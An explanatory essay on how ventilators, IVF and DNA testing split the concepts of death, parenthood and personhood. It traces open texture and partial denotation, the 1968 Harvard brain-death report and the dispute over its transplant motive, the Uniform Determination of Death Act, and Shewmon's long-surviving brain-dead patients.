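# How technology split the concepts of death, parenthood and personhood, and who decided what each would mean

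## What does it mean for a moral concept to split?

Much of law and morality depends on the concepts of death, motherhood, fatherhood and personhood. For most of history people could apply these concepts without defining them precisely, because the features that marked each one occurred together. From the 1950s onwards, ventilators, in vitro fertilisation (IVF, the fertilisation of eggs outside the body), DNA tests and embryo freezing separated those features. In a *concept split*, features that always occurred together become separated, and one word then has two or more possible meanings. Each narrower meaning is a *successor concept*. The successors of "mother", for example, include the genetic mother, who supplied the egg, and the gestational mother, who carried the pregnancy.

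A split in a moral concept is hard to live with because duties, rights and attitudes depend on the concept. Together these are its *weight*. A mother, for example, may bring her child home from hospital and must support it. When a man dies, his wife may remarry, his heirs inherit, and a surgeon may take his heart. While the features of motherhood occurred together, nobody had to ask which of them the weight depended on. After a split, somebody has to decide which successor concept takes the weight, or which ones share it.

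Death is the clearest case. Until the mid-twentieth century, doctors pronounced a patient dead when they found no heartbeat, breathing or consciousness. These three signs occurred together because the heart and brain depend on each other. The brainstem, the lowest part of the brain, drives breathing, so when it fails, breathing stops and the heart stops within minutes from lack of oxygen. When the heart fails first, the brain loses its blood supply, the patient loses consciousness within seconds, and the brain dies soon afterwards.

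The mechanical ventilator interrupted this sequence. *Moral Uncertainty in Technomoral Change* (Nickel, Kudina and van de Poel, 2022) describes how the machine, developed in the early 1950s, kept patients' hearts going by pumping air into their lungs. The heart needs oxygen, but it generates its own rhythm and needs no signal from the brain. Some of these patients showed no brain activity on an electroencephalogram (EEG), a recording of the brain's electrical activity. Suppose such a patient's brain has permanently stopped working. The patient is alive by the circulatory criterion, on which a person is dead when circulation and breathing have permanently ended, but dead by the whole-brain criterion, on which a person is dead when all functions of the entire brain have permanently ended. Before the ventilator, anyone who met one criterion met the other within minutes, so doctors had never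 needed to know which one they were following.

The neurologist C. Miller Fisher, describing comatose patients in 1955, complained that "we had no language to describe them". In 1957 anaesthesiologists turned to Pope Pius XII, who replied that defining death was a task for doctors. Nickel and colleagues report that two American newspapers interpreted his statement in opposite ways. One reported that doctors had the right to do everything possible to keep such a person alive, and the other that they were allowed to withdraw the artificial means. In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed its own criteria for death.

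### Why past usage gives no answer

The established meaning of "dead" may not settle whether the word applies to the patient on the ventilator, however carefully we study it. The Austrian philosopher Friedrich Waismann gave a general reason for this doubt in 1945, which he called *open texture* (in German, *Porosität der Begriffe*, the porosity of concepts). *Open Texture and Analyticity* (Shapiro and Roberts, 2019) defines a word as having open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor any other fact determines whether the word applies. Waismann's first example was a cat that grows to a gigantic size, or that comes back to life after dying. Nothing English speakers have ever done with the word "cat" determines whether this would be a cat with extraordinary properties or a member of a new species.

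Open texture differs from vagueness. "Tall" is vague, but people who need a sharper word can agree to count a man as tall if he is at least 1.835 metres. With open texture, nobody can draw the line in advance, because nobody knows what kind of doubtful case will arise. In a dictionary entry that Shapiro and Roberts quote, the philosopher Simon Blackburn observes that "mother" was never vague in ordinary use, yet its open texture appears once one woman can produce the ovum, another carry the foetus and a third rear the baby. Blackburn thinks it fruitless to keep asking which is the "real" mother. Shapiro and Roberts trace such cases to a failed presupposition. Speakers assumed that one woman did all these things (adoption and stepmothers aside), and the word worked as long as that was true.

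Unlike a philosopher, a registrar who has to fill in a birth certificate can't stop there. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart adopted Waismann's idea, as *Friedrich Waismann's Open Texture Argument* (2023) notes, and used it to explain why judges sometimes have to make a choice when the existing rules don't settle a case.

One objection to Waismann draws on Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam, who argued in the 1970s that some words name natural kinds. On their view, "gold" refers to whatever shares the underlying nature of the usual samples, so chemists could discover that gold is the element with atomic number 79 without changing the word's meaning. If death is a natural kind, physiologists might likewise discover what it had been all along. Shapiro and Roberts take no side on the metaphysics, but they point out that classification depends on purposes, and that science is only one of these.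 Cooks, for example, group tomatoes with lettuce, while biologists group them with oranges. The objection has some force for death, which is at least partly a biological event, and defenders of both criteria have argued that theirs identifies the death of the organism. It has much less force for motherhood, because a complete biological account of a pregnancy with another woman's egg would still include two women who each have part of what used to make someone a mother.

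Ben-Yami (2025), in *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, objects instead that Waismann does not properly separate what a word covers from what anyone can know. Doctors could easily confuse the two at the bedside. In the 1950s they were unsure whether a flat EEG meant that a patient would not survive, and they could find out by following more patients. No recording could show whether a patient who would certainly never recover was already dead, because that depends on what the word "dead" covers.

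### Partial denotation

Open texture explains why the old concept doesn't settle whether it applies to the new case, but not how to interpret what people had already said using the word. The American philosopher Hartry Field gave an account of this in *Theory change and the indeterminacy of reference* (1973), using an example from physics.

In Newton's mechanics a body has one mass, but in relativity two quantities could be called its mass. Proper mass, or rest mass, is the same however fast the body moves. Relativistic mass is the proper mass divided by √(1 − v²/c²), where v is the body's speed and c the speed of light, so it grows as the body speeds up. At the speed of an airliner the two differ by less than one part in a trillion. At six tenths of the speed of light, a body with a proper mass of 1 kilogram has a relativistic mass of 1.25 kilograms. In a passage quoted in Norton's *Dense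 and Sparse Meaning Spaces* (2017), the historian of science Thomas Kuhn remarked that Newtonian and Einsteinian mass can be measured in the same way only at low relative velocities.

Ryan (2002), in *Feyerabend and incommensurability*, explains Field's view that there is no fact of the matter about whether Newton was talking about relativistic mass or proper mass. Newton held that momentum is mass times velocity, which is true of relativistic mass and false of proper mass. He also held that mass does not change with speed, which is true of proper mass and false of relativistic mass. For Field, Newton's word therefore *partially denoted* each quantity and fully denoted neither. This differs from ordinary ambiguity because the word partially denoted both quantities each time Newton used it, whereas a modern physicist who uses "mass" in both senses means one of them on each occasion.

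The sentences containing such a word still sort themselves out. If a sentence comes out true whichever quantity we put in, it is true, and Newton's statement that a body of greater mass takes more force to accelerate passes this test. If it comes out false both ways, it is false. If the answers differ, the sentence has no determinate truth value. The same test works for statements about death, though Field did not apply it there:

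| Statement | By the circulatory criterion | By the whole-brain criterion | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| No dead person will ever wake | true | true | true |
| No dead person has a beating heart | true | false | indeterminate |
| Everyone whose brain has stopped for good is dead | false | true | indeterminate |
| The second and third statements together | false | false | false |

A doctor in 1940 would have accepted all four rows. The ventilator proved the last one false, but we can repair it by giving up either half.

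According to Ryan, John Earman and Arthur Fine replied to Field in 1977 that Newton had meant proper mass all along. David Papineau raised a deeper difficulty, which is that Field himself thought many current scientific terms indeterminate. If "proper mass" is one of them, it is hard to see how any of Newton's sentences could be determinately true. For Norton, whether a word keeps its referent when theories change depends on how many candidates there are for it to refer to. If they are few and far apart, the word can keep its referent through large changes of theory, because there is no better candidate nearby. On that view, a concept can split only if at least two candidates fit past use about equally well, which has to be shown for each concept separately. The case seems good for "dead" and "mother", because people using those words almost never had to tell the candidates apart.

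Physicists have since largely settled on one successor. Brown (2007), in *On the concept of mass in relativity*, reports that relativistic mass had been going out of use for about fifteen years, and the theoretical physicist Strassler writes that in particle theory "mass" without a modifier now means rest mass. Physicists argued over which meaning was logically tidier and would least confuse beginners. No one's parental rights or inheritance depended on the choice, so although physics shows how a word comes to have two meanings, it is a poor model of how to choose between them when the choice has such consequences.

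A successor can also split again. Field, in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, points out that Newton had already found "heavier than" to be indeterminate between having more mass and having more weight, that Einstein then did the same to "more massive than", and that future physicists may find distinctions we miss. (Research on artificial agents has a related problem, the ontological crisis, in which an agent's values are stated in terms that its new model of the world no longer contains.)

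### Three causes of a split

The ventilator made it possible for a heart to keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped working. No such bodies had existed before, so there was no practice of treating them as dead or as alive, and no family had arranged its life around either answer.

IVF divided the role of mother by allowing one woman to supply the egg and another to carry the pregnancy, where one woman used to do both. The conflict this can cause is a greater difficulty than describing the case, since both women may want the rights and duties of a mother, or both may refuse them.

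Paternity tests differed from both of these by revealing a separation that already existed. Some husbands have always raised children whom other men fathered, so the features of fatherhood never occurred together without exception, but nobody could tell when they didn't. The law presumed that a married woman's husband was the father of her child, and one could read that presumption as a guess about biology or as a rule about families. The two readings hardly ever led to different results while nobody could check the guess. DNA testing made it possible to check, which forced a choice between them. Unlike the ventilator, it could also upset answers that families had lived by for years.

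### Human being, legal person, moral status

"Person" is especially difficult because its everyday use mixes three ideas from different fields. A *human being* is a living organism of the species *Homo sapiens*. A *legal person* is anything the law treats as able to hold rights or duties. A being has *moral status* if its interests count for its own sake.

An ordinary adult is a human being, a legal person and a being with moral status, so we seldom notice the differences between the three. A company is a legal person that can own property, sign contracts and be sued, but it is not a human being, and few people think it has interests that matter apart from those of the people involved in it. New Zealand's parliament made the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. A dog is neither a human being nor, almost anywhere, a legal person, but most people believe that tormenting a dog wrongs it.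 Enslaved people in the United States were human beings with full moral status, but the law treated them as property while still punishing them for crimes. Legal personhood can therefore be partial, since the law can impose duties on people while denying them rights.

The three ideas differ in who can settle them. A biologist can usually say whether something is a human organism (a living skin cell is human, but it is not a human organism). A legislature can make something a legal person by statute. Neither the biology nor the statute establishes moral status, which remains a matter for argument. A further premise is therefore needed to get from "an embryo is human" to "an embryo has a right to life", or from "the law does not treat it as a person" to "we may do as we like with it".

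### Research on conceptual disruption

A group of philosophers, many of them at Dutch universities, studies such cases as "conceptual disruption". Van de Poel, Hopster and colleagues, introducing a 2023 book on the subject, ask whether a humanoid robot that looks and acts like a human is a person or an inert machine. Nickel (2020), in *Disruptive Innovation and Moral Uncertainty*, examines innovations that undermine established moral norms without clearly leading to new ones, and considers whether the resulting uncertainty is itself a harm, since it prevents people from knowing what they owe one another. *What is conceptual disruption?* (2024) rejects accounts based on uncertainty and defines disruption as an interruption in the normal functioning of concepts. By that definition, the concept of death could be disrupted if two hospitals applied different criteria for it, even if each were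 completely confident in its own. Hopster and Löhr distinguish gaps, overlaps and misalignments among concepts. They argue that when people deliberately revise a concept after a disruption (conceptual engineering), the main aim is to preserve its function, and improving it is secondary.

### Possible responses

According to Shapiro and Roberts, a linguistic community can decide an unforeseen case one way or the other, let the word take several senses, or coin new terms. New terms help people talk about the case, but "genetic mother" and "gestational mother" don't settle which woman takes the baby home. When moral or legal consequences depend on the word, there are at least six possible responses, and courts and legislatures have tried them all.

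- Choose one successor. In English law the woman who gives birth is the mother, whoever supplied the egg.
- Accept either. Most American states count a person as dead when either the circulatory or the whole-brain criterion is met.
- Add a tie-breaker. In 1993 California's Supreme Court found that a genetic and a gestational mother both had a claim, and chose the one who had intended to raise the child.
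- Answer differently for different purposes. Since 2003 British law has allowed some men who died before their child's conception to appear on the birth certificate as the father, without being the father for any other legal purpose.
- Create a new category. Tennessee's Supreme Court held in 1992 that frozen embryos are neither persons nor property, and placed them in between.
- Leave the matter to the people concerned. New Jersey exempts patients from the whole-brain criterion if it would violate their religious beliefs.

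Which of these approaches works depends on the concept. If the law accepts either criterion of death, the one met first decides in practice. Accepting either criterion of motherhood gives the child two mothers, or leaves two women disputing who the mother is. Using different answers for different purposes works well enough for a birth certificate and an estate, but a patient cannot be dead for the surgeon who removes the heart and alive for the prosecutor. A new category has no legal effect until someone writes rules for it, because existing laws refer to the old ones. If individuals are left to choose, the law still needs a default for those who never did, and it may be too late to ask a patient already on a ventilator.

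## Was death redefined in 1968 to supply organs?

In 1968 a committee at Harvard Medical School proposed that doctors declare a patient dead once the brain had permanently stopped, even if the heart was still beating. One of its two stated reasons was that the old criteria caused controversy over obtaining organs for transplants. Critics have argued ever since that the committee redefined death to supply organs. Defenders reply that neurologists had been working towards the same criteria since the early 1950s because of the ventilator. Historians have found support for both sides in the committee's letters and drafts.

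### Ventilators and transplants before 1968

During a polio epidemic in 1952, doctors at the Blegdam hospital in Copenhagen artificially ventilated patients who could not breathe, and halved deaths from the disease. The hospital usually gets the credit for the first intensive care unit, according to *The Neurology of Death and the Dying Brain*.

Ventilators also kept hearts beating after the brain had failed. *History of brain death as death* (De Georgia, 2014) describes a patient whom the neurologist Robert Schwab examined at Massachusetts General Hospital in 1954. After a massive brain haemorrhage, the patient had no reflexes, no breathing and no electrical activity in the brain. Schwab and his colleagues considered the patient dead although the heart was still beating, and turned off the respirator.

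In 1959 two pairs of French doctors described the condition in print. Wertheimer and Jouvet called it "death of the nervous system". Mollaret and Goulon called it *coma dépassé*, a state beyond coma. According to the neurologist Wijdicks, their 23 patients had lost consciousness, brainstem reflexes and breathing, and had flat EEGs. All died of cardiac arrest within days, but Mollaret and Goulon hesitated to call them dead before their hearts stopped. They asked whether doctors were entitled to withdraw care based on tests that "pretend to know the boundary between life and death".

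Schwab had fewer doubts. In 1963 he proposed three requirements for declaring death despite a heartbeat: no reflexes or spontaneous movements, no breathing, and a flat EEG. By 1968 he had reported on 90 patients who met them. None survived, and autopsies found extensive destruction of brain tissue in all of them.

Surgeons were learning to transplant kidneys during the same years, partly in the same city. Joseph Murray, at the Peter Bent Brigham Hospital in Boston, transplanted a kidney between identical twins in 1954 and performed the first successful kidney transplant from a dead donor in 1962. Organs deteriorate once they lose their blood supply, so kidneys from donors on ventilators whose hearts were still beating were more likely to work, but many surgeons were uneasy about using such donors.

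Some surgeons went ahead before 1968. *The Right to Die* (Beecher, 1967) describes a 1963 case in Newcastle in which doctors put a man on a respirator after he had a head injury and stopped breathing. A day later, with his wife's consent, surgeons removed a kidney, and the doctors then turned the machine off. A medical witness told the inquest that the man had "virtually died" when he went on the respirator, although in law he died when it stopped. At a London symposium in 1966, the Belgian surgeon Guy Alexandre described taking organs from patients who met criteria much like Schwab's and also had falling blood pressure. Some colleagues admired him for it, and others thought it ethically suspect.

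Christiaan Barnard performed the first human heart transplant in Cape Town on 3 December 1967. The operation made the subject famous, but it did not rely on a new criterion of death. According to *Reperfusion Strategies in Donation After Circulatory Death Heart Transplantation*, Barnard's team stopped the donor's ventilation in the operating theatre and waited until her heart had shown no electrical activity for five minutes. A medical examiner then pronounced her dead, and the surgeons opened her chest.

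### The committee and its report

Henry Beecher, who chaired the Harvard committee, was an anaesthesiologist at Massachusetts General Hospital. Palmieri writes in *Treating the Body as a Thing* that Beecher had publicly criticised 22 experiments in 1966 on people who had not properly understood the risks or did not know that they were subjects. In September 1967, three months before Barnard's operation, Beecher asked Robert Ebert, dean of the medical school, for a meeting about the ethical problems of the "hopelessly unconscious patient".

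Ebert appointed the committee in January 1968. Its thirteen members included three neurologists (Schwab, Raymond Adams and Derek Denny-Brown), a neurosurgeon (William Sweet), a physiologist (Clifford Barger), a biochemist (Jordi Folch-Pi) and a professor of public health (Dana Farnsworth). Murray and John Merrill, the kidney specialist who had worked with him on the early transplants, were also members. William Curran taught law, Everett Mendelsohn was a historian of science, and Ralph Potter taught social ethics at Harvard Divinity School. The committee finished in under six months, after six drafts, and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published its report on 5 August.

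The Ad Hoc Committee of the Harvard Medical School's *A Definition of Irreversible Coma* sets out four tests:

- The patient is unaware of everything and does not respond even to intense pain.
- During at least an hour of observation the patient makes no spontaneous movement and does not breathe unaided. If the patient is on a respirator, doctors turn it off for three minutes and watch for any effort to breathe.
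- The patient has no reflexes. The pupils stay wide in bright light, for example, and the eyes do not move when a doctor runs ice water into the ears.
- The EEG is flat, preferably over at least ten minutes of recording. Doctors should use this test when a machine is available, but it only confirms the other three.

Doctors must repeat the tests at least 24 hours later and find no change. They must also rule out a body temperature below 32.2°C and sedative drugs such as barbiturates, since either can make the results unreliable.

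The physician in charge then consults at least one other doctor involved in the case, declares death, and turns off the respirator. Doctors inform the family but should not make them decide. The committee insisted on declaring death first because otherwise doctors would be turning off the respirator of someone who was still legally alive. It also advised that anyone involved in a later transplant should stay out of the decision.

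The committee gave two reasons for wanting a new criterion. Resuscitation was leaving patients with beating hearts and irreversibly damaged brains, which burdened the patients, their families, the hospitals and other people who needed the beds. The committee also said that obsolete criteria "can lead to controversy in obtaining organs for transplantation". Neither is a reason to think the patients are dead, because the families' distress and the need for organs would be just as great if the patients were alive.

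The committee offered very little support for that step. It stated that any organ that has stopped functioning for good is "for all practical purposes dead", which is a reason for calling the brain itself dead. *Neuroscience and Brain Death Controversies* accepts the statement but objects that a new definition of death also needs a concept on which the loss of one organ amounts to the death of the whole organism. The committee also remarked that a stopped heart used to be an accurate enough criterion, because the brain would die within minutes. This treats the heartbeat as a sign of the brain's condition. But past usage fits the circulatory criterion just as well, so history alone can't establish that the death of the brain is the death of the organism. The committee's report cites only one work, Pius XII's 1957 address, in which the Pope had left the question to doctors.

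The members disagreed about this step. Schwab, who had turned off a respirator on the same reasoning in 1954, now urged Beecher: "Do not attempt to redefine death." He wanted the committee only to agree on what irreversible coma was. In his copy of a draft, Murray crossed out "irreversible coma" and wrote "death". In De Georgia's account, Beecher ended the argument by calling any "updating" of the moment of death legally impossible for the present. But Beecher had already used that sentence in a lecture in December 1967, before the committee existed, so it can't have been his answer to the drafts.

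The committee wrote in the first sentence of its report that its primary purpose was "to define irreversible coma as a new criterion for death", and it instructed doctors to declare death while the heart is beating. This is bolder than the bioethicist Robert Truog suggests in the Harvard Gazette's *Death is universal, but sometimes murky*, where he describes the committee as confident about the coma but tentative about death, which he says it mentioned only in the subtitle.

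### What the letters and drafts contain

In *A change of heart and a change of mind?*, Giacomini (1997) studied the committee's files, the proceedings of a conference on transplant ethics, and the medical literature and media of the preceding decades. She rejected the idea that ventilators and the EEG had determined how brain death would be defined. Researchers argued over its features throughout the 1960s, and in her view transplant interests, "perhaps more kidney than heart", particularly influenced the final criteria. Her emphasis on kidneys is plausible, since surgeons had been transplanting them for over a decade and many patients were waiting for one.

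Several documents support her. On 30 October 1967 Beecher wrote to Ebert that it was time to reconsider the definition of death, and that every major hospital had patients "stacked up" waiting for donors. Ebert's invitation to Murray in January 1968 mentioned the ethical problems of transplantation. A draft of 11 April said that merely defining brain death "would not advance the cause of organ transplantation", because it would not settle when surgeons might remove a vital organ. A draft of 3 June referred to a "great need" for the tissues and organs of the hopelessly comatose.

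Ebert objected to the final draft's wording of this. He warned Beecher that readers would suspect a wish "to redefine death in order to make viable organs more readily available" (quoted in LaFleur 2010, *Peripheralized in America*). He suggested saying instead that obsolete criteria can lead to controversy in obtaining organs, and the committee printed his phrase word for word. The sentence about transplants that critics usually quote from the report is therefore a softened version. One can read the change as concealment, or as a dean correcting a sentence that misrepresented what his colleagues meant.

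Giacomini also saw the influence of transplantation in particular choices, such as making the EEG optional, which allowed hospitals without the machine to apply the criteria. De Georgia gives a medical explanation for the same choice, which is that neurologists had come to recognise how much consciousness depends on the brainstem, and some thought the EEG unnecessary. Giacomini found that the transplant surgeons had tried to avoid being excluded from the diagnosis of death in individual cases, but the published text excludes them.

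Two historical studies from 2003 drew a different conclusion from the same papers. In *The neurologist and Harvard criteria for brain death*, Wijdicks found that the neurologists had supplied the criteria and that comments from Murray and Merrill changed nothing of substance. Adams, one of the principal authors, objected when he read that the final draft used the need for donor organs as an argument for redefining death.

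The historian Gary Belkin interviewed four members and a doctor who had stood in for Schwab during an illness. All except Sweet denied that making organs easier to obtain had been a concern. These denials came decades later from people whose reputations were involved, so they count for less than what the members wrote in 1968.

Belkin argues more broadly, in *Brain Death and the Historical Understanding of Bioethics*, that Beecher's work on brain death continued his campaign against unethical experiments. Beecher thought that treatment of no use to the patient intruded on the patient's rights, much as an experiment without consent did. He also considered transplants experimental and in need of rules. His December 1967 lecture fits this interpretation. It opens with a man who had been unconscious for over a year and whom doctors treated for pneumonia "because the nurses made us do it". Beecher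 estimated that such care cost about $30,000 a year and that the bed could have served 26 other patients. He listed people interested in transplantation among the "vested interests" pressing for a new definition, and warned of "selfish rationalization". Yet Palmieri notes that in the version Beecher published in June 1968, he wrote that society "can ill afford to discard" the organs of the hopelessly unconscious.

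The need for beds was real, but the new criterion could do little to meet it. Giacomini doubted that such patients were taking up many beds, but Belkin found that the number of hopelessly comatose patients at Massachusetts General had risen from 66 in 1954 to 398 in 1964. Most of those patients may not have qualified as dead under the Harvard tests, which required that a patient be unable to breathe unaided. Beecher did not mention a respirator when he described the man with pneumonia, and if the man was breathing unaided, he would have counted as alive. Patients who did meet the criteria usually died within days anyway.

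Robert Veatch, then a graduate student under both Beecher and Potter, recalls in *Would a Reasonable Person Now Accept the 1968 Harvard Brain Death Report?* (2018) that doctors had not clearly separated the question of when to stop life support from that of when someone was dead. By his account, the committee's first purpose was to relieve the burdens of hopeless treatment. Its members sensed that "defining" the patients as dead would make it legitimate to stop treatment, and noted that this would also help in obtaining organs. Most of them did not appreciate that they were dealing with both a question of medical fact, whether a brain had irreversibly stopped functioning, and one of social policy, whether to treat a human being with a dead brain and a beating heart as dead.

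### One motive, or the decisive one?

Obtaining organs was certainly one of the committee's motives, since it gave that reason in print. The stronger claim that this was the decisive motive must be tested separately for the committee's choice of criteria, its timing and its use of the word "death".

Transplantation explains little of what the criteria contain. Schwab had proposed most of them in 1963, and the French descriptions were older. *The concept of brain death did not evolve to benefit organ transplants* (Machado and colleagues, 2007) traces the concept to intensive care and attributes the growth of transplantation to surgery and to drugs that suppress the immune system. The World Medical Association also issued its own declaration on death, in Sydney, on the day the Harvard report appeared, and explained that it had taken up the question "long before the present heart transplant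 furor".

The timing is less clear. Beecher approached Ebert about unconscious patients in September 1967, before Barnard's operation, but by the end of October he was writing about the shortage of donors. *Seeking an ethical and legal way of procuring transplantable organs*, a critical commentary, accepts that the concept of brain death came from intensive care and argues that transplant medicine then "seized upon" it. This account fits the letters better than the view that death was redefined to supply organs or the view that transplantation played no part.

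Transplantation was probably the main reason the committee chose the word "death". Doctors can stop treatment if they have a reliable diagnosis of irreversible coma and permission to act on it, but a surgeon can take a beating heart only from a patient who is already dead, under what bioethicists later named the dead donor rule. Murray's corrections and the April draft both support this explanation. But American doctors in 1968 could not be sure that they had permission to stop treatment. Clinton (2025), in *Defining Death Anew*, points out that there was no consistently accepted way to take a living comatose patient off support, and that a court first recognised a surrogate's right to refuse such treatment in the Quinlan case of 1976. A doctor who wanted only to turn off a respirator therefore also had a reason to call the patient dead. The evidence doesn't show that the committee would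 have defined only coma, and not death, if nobody had been transplanting organs.

### Jonas's objection

The philosopher Hans Jonas, a German Jew who had left Nazi Germany and taught in New York, thought the transplant motive explained everything new in the proposal. He presented his case in September 1968 at a conference that Beecher attended, and the journal *Daedalus* printed it the following spring. He praised Beecher's integrity and, according to Currie's *The redefinition of death*, saw nothing wrong with disconnecting a patient whose coma was truly irreversible. Even the Catholic Church, which he called "for once eminently reasonable", did not require extraordinary treatment in hopeless cases. Jonas argued that doctors therefore needed no new definition of death to disconnect such patients. In his view, the new definition's practical effect was to let doctors keep the respirator on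 so that surgeons could take organs in conditions that people would previously have called vivisection.

Jonas also wrote, "We do not know with certainty the borderline between life and death". He argued that a definition cannot replace the missing knowledge, so doctors should lean towards treating the patient as alive. Finally, he saw in the proposal an old dualism of soul and body, with the brain in place of the soul. He held that the whole living body was part of the person, and that an utterly helpless patient had a claim to "utter protection".

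LaFleur maintains that American doctors and bioethicists have ignored these arguments rather than answer them. Beecher's public response was certainly thin. When The Harvard Crimson reported in January 1971 that philosophers and theologians had called the definition "callous", "unsavory" and "dangerous", he told the paper that doctors had accepted it as an ethical definition. Clinton reports a better reply from 1970, in which Beecher wrote that "only a very bold man" would try to define death. He left that task to philosophers and theologians, and treated the criteria as a technical matter that doctors could change without changing the concept. This distinction works as long as the brain and heart criteria agree. They conflict when a patient has a dead brain and a beating heart, and whoever chooses between them is deciding what "dead" covers.

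The argument that nobody needed a new definition to stop treatment is ethically correct but understates the legal risk doctors faced before 1976. The argument from uncertainty is harder to assess because it involves two doubts, whether a patient might recover and what the word "dead" covers, and evidence can reduce only the first. In a National Institutes of Health study in the 1970s, 185 of 187 patients with coma, no breathing and a flat EEG went on to cardiac arrest. The two survivors had drugs in their bodies, which the Harvard rules require doctors to exclude. When the doubt is about the word, Jonas's appeal to caution has to rest on what we owe a helpless patient, not on ignorance. His remaining charge was that the proposal confused a person with a brain, and later defenders tried to answer it with a biological theory of the brain's role in the body.

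### Does the motive discredit the criterion?

Veatch distinguishes questions of fact from questions of policy. Whether a brain has permanently stopped is a medical question, and the accuracy of the tests doesn't depend on what the people who wrote them hoped to gain. If death itself is also a biological fact, neither the need for organs nor the committee's wish to obtain them is evidence for or against the claim that these patients are dead.

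If where to draw the line between life and death is partly a matter of policy, the benefit to other patients may be a legitimate reason, and no one needs to hide it. Truog takes this view. He told the Harvard Gazette that nobody had ever made a convincing link between irreversible unconsciousness and death, and that brain death is not biological death. He still thinks brain death is a reasonable place to draw the line, because it lets families begin to mourn and "most importantly" lets the patient donate organs, which has saved or improved hundreds of thousands of lives. Jonas would have refused to count that benefit at all while the body lived, a moral disagreement that the letters in the Harvard archive cannot settle.

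The motive does weaken the committee's authority, which matters because the committee gave so little argument and asked doctors to rely largely on its expertise. Beecher warned in December 1967 that a new definition of death, when some people had a vested interest in it, "could lead to public questioning and doubt". The committee guarded against that interest by keeping transplant doctors out of the decision to declare a patient dead, although two transplant doctors were on the committee when it wrote the criteria.

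## Why does the law recognise two ways of being dead, and has the arrangement held?

The Harvard committee could advise doctors, but American law still treated a patient with a beating heart as alive. In 1970 Kansas became the first state to change this, with a statute that offered two alternative definitions of death. In 1972 the lawyer Alexander Capron and the physician Leon Kass objected that its wording suggested two separate kinds of death. Other states passed differently worded statutes or none, so the same patient could be legally dead in one state but not in another.

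The Uniform Law Commission, which drafts model laws for the states to adopt, tried to end this confusion in 1980 with the Uniform Determination of Death Act. A presidential commission on medical ethics, whose staff Capron directed, helped develop the Act and published the case for it in *Defining Death* (1981). Bernat, a neurologist who has defended the whole-brain criterion since 1981, reports in *Challenges to Brain Death in Revising the Uniform Determination of Death Act* (2023) that a large majority of states enacted the Act with few or no changes. American doctors still use both criteria. But the original argument for treating them as signs of the same event has lost much of its support, and the Act's wording does not match how doctors test for death.

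### What the Act requires

Under the Act a person is dead after "irreversible cessation of circulatory and respiratory functions" or after "irreversible cessation of all functions of the entire brain, including the brain stem". A second sentence requires doctors to determine death "in accordance with accepted medical standards". Each phrase has consequences for particular patients:

- **Either loss is enough.** The criterion that a patient meets first decides the matter.
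- **Circulatory and respiratory functions.** A patient with a high spinal injury may never breathe unaided again, but is alive because the blood still circulates.
- **All functions of the entire brain.** The Act makes no exception for minor functions. The presidential commission did distinguish functions, which a doctor can observe in a neurological examination, from the activity of isolated brain cells, which may continue after death.
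- **Including the brain stem.** Patients in a vegetative state show no awareness but have a working brainstem and breathe unaided, so they are alive.
- **Irreversible.** The Act does not define this word, which matters most when surgeons take organs minutes after a heart has stopped.
- **Accepted medical standards.** Doctors choose the tests and can improve them without a new statute. Capron and Kass had recommended this division of labour, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Death*. They thought legislators should set a general physiological standard and leave specific tests to medicine.

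### Do the two criteria detect one event?

The presidential commission kept the circulatory criterion partly to reassure doctors that they could still use it for the great majority of patients, who die without a ventilator. In its view, each criterion gave doctors "a window on the same phenomenon", the end of the organism as a whole, so it did not think it was recognising two kinds of death.

On the commission's view, death is the end of the coordination that makes the body's parts into one living thing. Individual parts can survive longer, skin cells for hours and a transplanted kidney for decades. The brain, heart and lungs depend on each other so closely that if any one of them fails, the other two can no longer maintain that coordination. A ventilator can keep blood and air moving after the brain fails, but the commission considered such a body a collection of organs.

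Bernat and two colleagues, Charles Culver and Bernard Gert, pointed out within months that the Act does not follow from this argument. If there is only one event, the law should state one criterion. They proposed the irreversible loss of all brain functions, which doctors could establish in two ways. If the patient was not on a ventilator, a lasting loss of heartbeat and breathing would be enough evidence, because the brain soon dies too; otherwise, doctors would have to test the brain directly. Canada's Law Reform Commission proposed the same structure in 1981, but Manitoba was the only province to adopt it.

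The brain criterion, if treated as fundamental, implies that an early human embryo is never alive, because it has no brain. Yet biologists can tell a living embryo from a dead one by whether its cells still divide. Defenders can restrict the criterion to people who have already been born, or argue that we are essentially minds and so begin when the brain does. The restriction is reasonable in a statute but looks arbitrary as biology, because it doesn't explain why an organism that once lived without a brain can't do so again.

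The commission faced a different problem with its own version, because it had to explain why a machine may replace the work of one organ but not another. A pacemaker takes over the heart's rhythm, and nobody thinks its wearer is dead. A ventilator takes over the brain's control of breathing, yet the commission counted a brain-dead patient on a ventilator as dead. It therefore needed evidence that the brain also does something for the body that no treatment can replace. The evidence in 1981 was that brain-dead bodies soon failed whatever doctors did, as all 23 of the French patients described in 1959 had.

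### Shewmon's survivors

D. Alan Shewmon, an American paediatric neurologist who had once accepted brain death, tested this claim in *Chronic "brain death"* (1998). He searched more than 12,000 sources for patients whose hearts kept beating for at least a week after a diagnosis of brain death. He found about 175 and had enough information to analyse 56. Half of these lasted more than a month, nearly a third more than two months, seven more than six months and four more than a year. Younger patients lasted longer, as did those whose original injury was confined to the brain. Many were unstable at first but later improved, and some went home on ventilators.

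We cannot infer from these figures how long a typical brain-dead patient could last, because doctors usually turn off the ventilator or surgeons take the organs within days, and unusual survivors are more likely to appear in print. Critics also doubted whether doctors had tested all of the patients properly. But the claim that a body cannot function as a whole without a brain is general, so a single reliable exception would refute it. Shewmon's longest survivor, a boy who had contracted meningitis at four, lasted about twenty years. The pathologists who examined him afterwards reported in 2006 that his brain had calcified and that they found no nerve cells in it.

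Shewmon later pointed out that brain-dead bodies can digest food, excrete waste, heal wounds and fight infections. Children can grow and go through puberty, and pregnant women have carried foetuses for weeks until doctors could deliver them. He concluded that the organs coordinate among themselves, and that the brain adjusts and improves this coordination. Bernat replies that technology is sustaining the parts of an organism that no longer exists as a whole. Most of his opponents agree that death is the end of the organism as a whole, but deny that brain-dead bodies have reached it.

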